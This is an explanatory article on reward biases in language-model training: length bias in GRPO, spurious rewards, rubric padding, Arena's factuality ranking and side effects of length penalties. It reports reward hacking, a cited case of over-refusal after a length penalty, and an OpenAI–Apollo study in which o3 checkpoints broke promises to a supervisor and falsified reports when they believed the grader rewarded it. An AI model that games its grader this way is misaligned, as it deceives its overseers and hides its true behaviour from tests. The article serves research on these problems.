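Both answers are equally wrong, but training pushes down the probability of each token in the short one ten times as hard. The model's wrong answers therefore tend to get longer. Training favors short right answers, because they get more credit per token. Longer wrong answers earn no extra reward, so this side effect comes from the update rule and would occur even with a perfect answer key.

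Other papers support the mechanism but differ on how large its effect is. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than models trained only on right ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias is fairly small in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance in each update, but that it matters more in GSPO, a related method.

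It is unclear how much the bias contributed to R1-Zero's own growth in length. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives the same GRPO formula as Liu and colleagues, which divides by length, but the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives a formula without that division. R1-Zero's wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters and its right ones 4,965, which looks like the predicted pattern. But the base model's wrong answers were already longer by about the same factor (1,039 characters against 621), and Liu and colleagues suggest that harder questions lead to both longer answers and more errors.

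Several groups had reproduced the growth in length with PPO, an older algorithm whose formula does not divide by length. This does not rule out the bias as the cause, because Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided by length anyway.

#### Accuracy and length after the correction

Liu and colleagues' corrected version of GRPO, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. They compared the two methods on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. At first, length rose with the reward under both. It kept rising under GRPO after the reward had nearly leveled off, but not under Dr. GRPO. On five math benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO. The same difference in length appeared with a small Llama model.

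Only some of the growth accompanied real learning. Dr. GRPO removes an unintended pressure toward longer responses, whereas a length penalty adds pressure toward shorter ones. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, such a penalty made a model overconfident and less accurate.

### When longer reasoning helps

Solving a hard problem can require a long answer. For example, when training R1-Zero, DeepSeek at first cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, then doubled the limit after 8,200 of 10,400 training steps. Answer length and accuracy both jumped at that point.

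Liu and colleagues also tested several models with two limits on answer length. The R1-Distill models are small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, and Oat-Zero-7B is the team's own model, trained with Dr. GRPO. The table shows average accuracy on the five math benchmarks.

| Model | Up to 3,000 tokens | Up to 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 22.0% | 41.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28.5% | 54.7% |
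| OpenReasoner-Zero-7B | 43.0% | 45.9% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 51.4% | – |

The higher limit nearly doubled the accuracy of the R1-Distill models. A model that reaches the limit mid-reasoning often never states its answer, so the gain shows that these models need to finish their reasoning. It doesn't show that another model would improve by writing more. Oat-Zero-7B came within about three points of the larger R1-Distill model with less than half the limit.

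*R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that rewarding length directly made answers much longer but left accuracy about the same. The researchers had hoped the reward would encourage more sophisticated reasoning about images. Singhal and colleagues had raised win rates with LLM judges by rewarding only length, whereas this experiment used questions with known answers.

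Length alone is not evidence of success or failure. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 sometimes "overthinks" simple questions. Developers can test whether extra reasoning helps by measuring accuracy at several token limits and reporting the lengths of right and wrong answers separately.

### Higher scores from random rewards

A rise in accuracy on a test with known answers is much better evidence than a rise in length. But it doesn't prove that the reward taught the model anything, as Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed by training models with deliberately useless rewards. They ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with one of three others:

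- a reward for any answer that put a result in the required box, right or wrong
- a reward for matching a label that the team knew to be wrong
- a reward given at random to half of the answers

The table shows the gains in percentage points on AIME 2024 and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Wrong label | +24.1 | +10.2 |
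| Random | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Format only | +13.8 | +10.3 |

If a paper had introduced the random reward under an impressive name and reported only that reward's result, the 21.4-point gain would have made the method look successful. The trained model did solve more of these problems, so the mistake would have been to credit the reward for the improvement.

The effect depended heavily on the model. Useless rewards also helped general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, though random ones worked less reliably on the smaller versions. The same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Shao and colleagues then tested two published training methods that use little or no labeled data. Both worked on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, failed on the others. Lambert, a coauthor, wrote in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that most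 papers on this kind of training had used Qwen 2.5, where it produces the largest gains.

#### Where the gain could come from

Shao and colleagues first pointed to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to reason in Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers although it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with useless rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more.

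Using code in more answers can explain only part of the improvement. If every answer had contained code and those answers had stayed as accurate as before, the model would have scored 60.9%, or 11.5 points more than its original 49.4%. Training with random rewards raised its score by almost twice as much.

The prompt format may explain much of the rest. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its standard template and 69.0% with the bare question, without any further training. In another team's tests, training with random rewards raised the model's score from 49.4% to about the same level, 70.8%. The two teams' settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but random rewards may mostly have restored an ability that the template suppressed. Correct rewards raised the score further, to 78.5%.

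In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the ability of random rewards to push a model in a particular direction to *clipping*, one of GRPO's limits on how much training can change the model. With a typical limit of 20%, an update stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a fifth, and stops lowering it once it has shrunk by a fifth. A token with a probability of 90% can't grow by a fifth without exceeding 100%, so the limit only restrains decreases. Random updates therefore tend to make likely tokens more likely and strengthen whatever the model already does most. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training under random rewards as mainly changing how concentrated the model's probabilities are.

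*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews this explanation and two others. One is contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that useless rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. The third explanation is that stronger models benefit regardless of family, and that the clipping effect is too small to matter. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open.

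Results on AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended, fit the contamination explanation. Useless rewards changed accuracy on this test by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards were clearly better.

Contamination probably doesn't fully explain these gains, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised a version of OLMo-2 from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out questions. The training prompts contained no math problems, only random tokens with an instruction to solve the problem and show the reasoning. The outcome was very different without the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. The paper treats such training as a way to measure abilities a model already has but doesn't use.

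All three explanations imply that a paper proposing a new reward should repeat the training with a random reward and report the difference. On MATH-500, rewarding correct answers raised scores by 7.7 points more than random rewards did, much less than the headline gain of 29.1 points. Shao and colleagues also recommend testing several model families.

### Rubrics that mostly ask for more

Most requests have no single correct answer. DeepSeek used learned reward models to train the final version of R1 on such requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit the reward models. Over the whole stage, R1's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its scores on AIME, MMLU and a set of graduate-level science questions changed by less than two points. DeepSeek accurately said that R1 had improved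 mainly in instruction following and user preference.

Rubrics are an alternative for these requests. Each question gets its own list of weighted criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms", and an LLM judge checks them one by one. The reward is

weight of the criteria met / total weight

where an answer meets a criterion against something undesirable by leaving it out. A language model often writes the rubric too. The instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sort criteria into essential, important and optional ones, plus pitfalls. They call for a criterion about conciseness only "if brevity is valued", and then only as an optional one.

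A hypothetical ten-point rubric illustrates the likely result. An answer earns one point for each of nine particular facts and one point for containing no errors. A short, accurate answer with four of the facts scores 5/10, while a long answer with seven of the facts and one dangerous mistake scores 7/10.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) found a similar imbalance in real rubrics. They classified 12,956 criteria for 500 medical questions. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria against errors and other unwanted content carried 8.6%.

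The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such rubrics. The share of presence criteria it met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the researchers followed the same questions through training, meeting presence criteria correlated with length at 0.53, while meeting absence criteria did not correlate with length.

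#### The same judges with and without the rubric

Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then compared answers from before and after training. Where both votes produced a clear winner, the judges preferred the trained model's answer 86% of the time with the rubric, but the original model's answer 82% of the time without it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model's answers 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 0.9 points lower for factual correctness, 2.9 lower for conciseness and 1.0 lower overall.

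The instructions probably contributed to this reversal. Judges without a rubric had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This is sensible for medical advice, but it also penalizes the kind of answer that rubric training produces. Whether a reader would agree with the judges therefore depends on how much that reader values completeness. No physicians compared the answers directly.

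The trained model's answers also contained more correct information. Meeting presence criteria was associated with more claims and more incorrect claims, but not with a higher *share* of incorrect claims. Someone who can check each statement may prefer the longer answer, but it exposes anyone who acts on every statement to more errors.

Length alone does not explain the decline in quality. The team ran the training in medicine and science, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each field to check the criteria.

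| Field and judge used in training | Growth in length | Change in overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Science, strong | 1.6 times | −0.31 |
| Science, weak | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Medicine, strong | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Medicine, weak | 4.1 times | −2.26 |

Answers lengthened more in medicine with the strong judge than in science with the weak one, but their quality fell less. The weak judge often gave answers credit for criteria they only partly met. By the end of the medical run, the three leading models unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria the weak judge had newly credited, up from 39% early on.

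The medical runs also show over-optimization. On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%, even as its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the strong judge reached about 32%. HealthBench would not fully detect padding, because 76% of its weight goes to things an answer should contain.

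Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence on rubric design correlational, and they ran each configuration only once. Repeating the training with more weight on accuracy and brevity would be a direct test.

### Models that follow the grader

With a stronger judge and a better rubric, a model may still learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because the model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behavior.

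The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other was fine-tuned on documents with the two preferences swapped. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

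| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which models could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

The team also tested matters of taste, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership and even fictional EU laws. The rise was clear on some tests and small or uncertain on others, including ordinary programming exercises. Preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. A model that behaves this way could adopt a grader's preferred style even if the comparisons and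 criteria used to train it were unbiased.

These versions of o3 are not the one OpenAI released, and the experiment did not measure answer length. It also does not suggest that o3's gains in programming were false, since a model can follow its grader and still write working code. The result matters more for tests of behavior. If the late version took an honesty test while believing that the grader rewarded honesty, it would break its promise only 9% of the time, and that score would not reveal that it breaks its promise 87% of the time when it believes the opposite.

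## Fact-checked rankings and shifting biases, 2026

The data company Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from Arena and disagreed with 52% of them. It argued that visitors skim two answers for about two seconds and pick the one that looks more impressive. In one example, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has almost twice the area, 117 square inches compared with about 64.

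Such examples show that voters sometimes miss plain errors, but the 52% is poor evidence of how often. Surge AI did not say how it chose the votes, who reviewed them, or how often the reviewers agreed with one another. Even careful judges disagree at times, as the researchers in OpenAI's summarization project did on 27% of comparisons. Two people choosing between two answers by coin flip would disagree half the time, so if Surge AI's sample was typical, 52% disagreement would mean that Arena's votes are practically random by Surge AI's standards. More likely, the sample was unusual or the reviewers judged by different criteria than the voters.

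Surge AI sells human evaluation, so it benefits if developers stop trusting Arena's volunteers. Arena has a commercial interest too. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

### How Arena checks facts

On July 14, 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that takes into account factual errors found in answers. Style control removes only the estimated effect of length and formatting on votes.

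Arena draws battles at random and extracts from each answer the claims that someone could verify on the web. It would keep a claim about the US president's age, for example, but drop one about whether the president is doing a good job. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims with verified labels, then averages them for each answer. The result of a battle between answers A and B is

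factuality result for A = logistic((average for A − average for B) / T)

where T is a constant that makes these results vary as much as the votes do. Finally, Arena fits a single Bradley–Terry strength for each model to both kinds of result. Apart from a small technical penalty, it minimizes

(1 − w) · error in predicting votes + w · error in predicting factuality results

The weight w is 25% by default. If there were only two models, a model's predicted win rate would be the weighted average of its vote share and its factuality result. A model with 60% of the votes but a factuality result of 40% would have a predicted win rate of 0.75 · 60% + 0.25 · 40%, or 55%, and its lead would shrink from 70 Elo points to 35. It would lose the lead only if its factuality result fell to 20%. A model with 52% of the votes would lose its lead at 44%, so the correction matters most between close competitors.

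The ranking is optional, and visitors who don't switch it on still see scores without the factuality results.

### What the checks found

Arena checked about 130,000 battles in ordinary text chat and 40,000 in which models could search the web. Text answers contained five claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true, which leaves about two false claims for every three answers. However, Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes the fact-checking as "very pedantic", so some of these errors would hardly matter to a reader.

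Arena reports a weak positive correlation between models' scores from votes and their scores for factual accuracy. This supports Surge AI's view that a high rank is poor evidence of accuracy, but not the stronger claim that voters reward made-up facts over correct ones. If they did so consistently, the correlation would probably be negative. Counting how often voters picked the less accurate of two answers would test that claim more directly. Arena has the votes and checked claims needed to do this, but its announcement includes only the relationship between the models' overall scores.

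As the weight on factuality increases, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rise or hold steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fall or hold steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 drop sharply. Most open models also lose points, with exceptions from Mistral and Tencent.

Newer models from almost every company have won more votes than their predecessors, but only OpenAI's have also become steadily more factual. Google's and Anthropic's models have stayed at about the same level over the past year, and the most factual Gemini models are still those of the 2.5 series. If either company had cited its rising Arena score as evidence of greater accuracy, Arena's own checks would have contradicted that claim. The new models may still have improved at coding or writing, which people vote on but which often involve few checkable claims.

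OpenAI's advantage also depends on the test. On AA-Omniscience, which asks hard questions without web search, Google and Anthropic models had the three best net scores in October. Those models are newer than the ones Arena ranked in July, so the results do not conflict.

### Whether the ranking favors saying less

Arena compares the average truth of two answers' claims, not the number of true claims. An invented example shows the consequence.

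| | Longer answer | Shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | 10 | 5 |
| Average probability of being true | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Expected true claims | 8.5 | 4.75 |
| Expected false claims | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The shorter answer wins, although the longer one contains almost twice as many true claims. The longer answer has 3.75 more true claims and 1.25 more false ones, so it is better unless a false claim does more than three times as much harm as a true claim does good. Someone looking for trip ideas would probably want the longer answer, while someone checking whether two drugs interact might want the shorter one.

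The average can also favor longer answers. It falls when a model adds a claim that is less certain than the rest, and rises when the model adds an obvious one. If the longer answer also included 30 trivial facts, each with a 0.99 probability of being true, its average would rise to 0.955 and it would beat the shorter answer, even though it would still contain all its original errors. Training a model on this measure could therefore, as a side effect, teach it to avoid difficult but useful claims or to pad its answers with safe ones.

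Arena also never penalizes an answer for containing no checkable claims. Such an answer ties with an opponent whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. A refusal gets the same factuality result as a complete and correct answer, much as "no comment" got full marks for truthfulness on TruthfulQA. Arena relies on votes, which carry 75% of the weight, to correct this, since people rarely prefer an answer that tells them nothing. Refusing to answer would therefore be a bad strategy, but a model might still gain a little by leaving out uncertain details that voters would not miss.

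Nobody has shown that any model rose in the ranking this way. Arena reports the average number of claims per answer for all models together. The numbers of true and false claims per answer for each model would show whether it rose by making fewer errors or just by saying less.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

AI agents that check facts may not treat all models alike. Arena (2026) reported in September that LLM judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, that model would choose them in 68% when judging.

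Some of this apparent favoritism may come from the judge's own limits. A judge that would get a question wrong itself may fail to recognize a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by comparing a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for other models' wrong answers. On 37,448 queries, only 51% of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. Comparing judges with people, as Arena did, does not rule out this explanation, because people may notice errors that the judge can't.

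Arena's fact-checkers are probably less prone to self-preference than a judge choosing between two complete answers, because they look for outside evidence on one claim at a time. They could still be too lenient toward mistakes they would have made themselves.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Correcting a bias during training can also backfire. A reward model usually has several biases, and a chat model that can no longer earn reward through one may come to rely on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues demonstrate this with a length penalty.

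The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open chat model, with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward was a public reward model's score minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in the answer. They ran each version with four random seeds. They tested the models on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and on TriviaQA, where a model must write its own answer. On TriviaQA, the models also output an estimate of how likely each answer was to be right.

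| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The penalty shortened the answers by a sixth, but on TriviaQA the model was right much less often and slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty had done no harm.

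The models trained without the penalty stayed at the starting level, so the penalty caused these changes. The size of the drop is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%, and most of the changes under the weaker penalty are too small to distinguish from chance.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging. Models tend to write more when they are unsure, and reward models often score confident answers above hedged ones, so dropping hedges shortens an answer and may also raise its score. This could explain the rise in confidence, but most of the growth in calibration error comes from the loss of accuracy, and it is less clear why hedging less would make a model get more trivia questions wrong. They did not directly test whether confidence had come to affect the reward more, or whether the penalized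 models declined to answer more often.

A length penalty may have other side effects. Lamparth and colleagues cite another team's experiment in which a model trained with the same kind of penalty became overcautious and refused too much. They also analyzed 14,375 answers from the Reddit conflicts that Cheng and colleagues used, and found that answers endorsing the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy. It did not clearly do so in their own experiment, but the starting model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers when a user objected, which left little room for an increase.

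### Possible results of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a model trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the uncorrected reward. They look at whether true quality changed and whether the correction also changed a side effect it did not target.

| True quality | Other side effects unchanged | Another side effect changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
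| Same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The strongest length penalty was a harmful substitution when quality was measured by TriviaQA accuracy. Contaminated success is the easiest outcome to mistake for a clean success, because the answers do improve. For example, a developer might cut enough padding to help readers without noticing that the model has become more flattering.

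The same method can also give different results depending on the data used to estimate the bias. People and LLM judges differ in how much they favor longer responses, so a correction based on people's judgments may succeed where one based on an LLM judge's fails.

### Why a fixed set of answers is not enough

Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a benchmark of existing answers, such as RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. The result of training also depends on which features occur together in the chat model's own answers, which can differ from those in the benchmark.

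An example adapted from their proof shows why. Suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations, and a developer removes length from the sum. If the features are normally distributed and β is 1, the reweighting rule implies that this correction changes average accuracy, compared with training on the original reward, by the *negative* of the correlation between length and accuracy in the starting model's answers. Average confidence likewise changes by the negative of its correlation with length. The table applies this to four starting models.

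| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length helps a model whose longer answers tend to ramble, but it removes some of the pressure toward accuracy in a model whose longer answers tend to be more accurate. Benchmark scores can't distinguish the four cases, because the reward model, the correction and the benchmark answers are identical in all of them. Measuring length can't distinguish them either, because it falls by one standard deviation each time.

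There is a partial exception when the benchmark answers come from the starting model, because a developer can then use the reweighting rule to predict what training will do. This works badly when training favors answers the starting model rarely gives, like the worst answer in Gans's example, which began with a probability of 2%.

A correction can also shrink the differences between scores without changing their order. A test that only checks which answer scores higher can't detect this, but the shrinkage affects training because the rule divides the reward by β. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, so the chat model stays closer to where it started. All its side effects may then shrink because the training was weaker.

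The theorem proves that a benchmark can miss these differences, but not that it usually does. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n sampling results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. Benchmarks are therefore useful for choosing which reward models to try, but they cannot be used to prove that a correction has worked.

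### What published remedies have shown

Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 papers on reducing biases in preference optimization. None reported enough evidence to establish a clean success. Five of the methods lowered true quality in at least one setting, two of them only in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another 12 papers reported better answers but did not make the necessary measurements of side effects. The remaining 13 did not measure answer quality. Some of the methods may still have worked exactly as intended.

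In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet reduced a reward model's preference for length and formatting by giving some training comparisons more weight than others. They then tested the model on RM-Bench, a fixed test that pairs right and wrong answers in different styles. The table shows how often the model chose the right answer.

| Style of the answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
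| Right answer longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both in the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Wrong answer longer or more formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The reward model relied less on style but did not get better at recognizing correct content, since its accuracy fell slightly when the styles matched. It also did much worse on a set of safety questions, a decline that Wang and colleagues traced to a small class of training comparisons. A second version that took each subject into account gained less in the last row (10.2 points) but raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. These results are good evidence about the reward model, but they don't show how a chat model trained with it would behave.

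#### Testing two corrections on new answers

Lamparth and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each request and used five reward models to select the best one, with and without correcting for length. One correction, Huang and colleagues' method, subtracts the average reward at each length.

When all requests were pooled, this method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection compares answers to the same request, and within single requests the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For three of the five reward models, the bias flipped from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones. The length-controlled win rate against selection without the correction was significantly below 50% for two reward models and above it for two others. All these differences were less than two points, so the method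 had little effect on this test. On a set of grade-school math problems, however, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one of the reward models.

The second correction, from *One Bias After Another*, was more successful. It improved the selected answers with four of the five reward models, raising the win rate to between 51.5% and 54.4%, but made them worse with the fifth, where the win rate fell to 46.2%. Three of the researchers had helped develop this method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

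### A procedure for checking a claimed gain

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on the answers that result. The following procedure is based on their advice and would also suit other changes to a reward.

1. **Choose the measurements in advance.** List the side effects that the change might cause, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Formatting, refusals and the number of factual claims are also worth measuring.
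2. **Produce new answers with both rewards.** Train two copies of the same starting model, one with the old reward and one with the new, using the same settings and several random seeds. A cheaper option is to draw many answers from the starting model and let each reward select the best.
3. **Measure correctness independently.** Use questions with known answers, and include some that the model must answer in its own words. For other requests, use judges who do not know the reward's criteria and have shown that they can recognize errors.
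4. **Measure every side effect on the new answers.** Compare the two models on the same requests, and report changes that the new reward was not supposed to cause.
5. **Repeat the test with another starting model.** Choose one from a different family, because the same correction can help one model and harm another. Also report how much the spread of the reward scores changed.
6. **If quality fell, try a weaker correction.** If a partial correction improves the answers, the original one was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction is probably removing something useful.

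For the length penalty, the third step would have exposed the loss on TriviaQA, and the fourth the rise in confidence. Outsiders who cannot retrain a model can still carry out these two steps if they have access to the old and new versions. They can then tell whether the new model is more accurate and what else changed, but not which part of the training was responsible.

Arena's factuality ranking provides part of this evidence because it checks models' newly written answers to real requests. It does not show whether a model got its score by hedging, refusing or making fewer claims, so the measurements in the fourth step are also necessary.

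#### Limits of the procedure

A developer can detect only the side effects that are measured. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend claiming only that no substitution occurred among the measured features. Averages can also hide changes. If a model becomes too confident about medicine and too hesitant about history, its average confidence may stay the same.

The third step is hardest for requests without a known answer. Lamparth and colleagues used trivia questions as a proxy for true quality, but these show little about whether a model gives good advice or writes well. For such requests, developers still need competent human judges, who may have their own biases.

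It is also uncertain how common harmful substitution is. The training experiment used one 3-billion-parameter chat model, one reward model and one set of requests, and limited answers to 256 tokens during training. A larger model might lose less accuracy under the same penalty, or develop a side effect that is harder to detect. To test this, companies would have to run such comparisons on their leading models and publish the results even when a correction failed.
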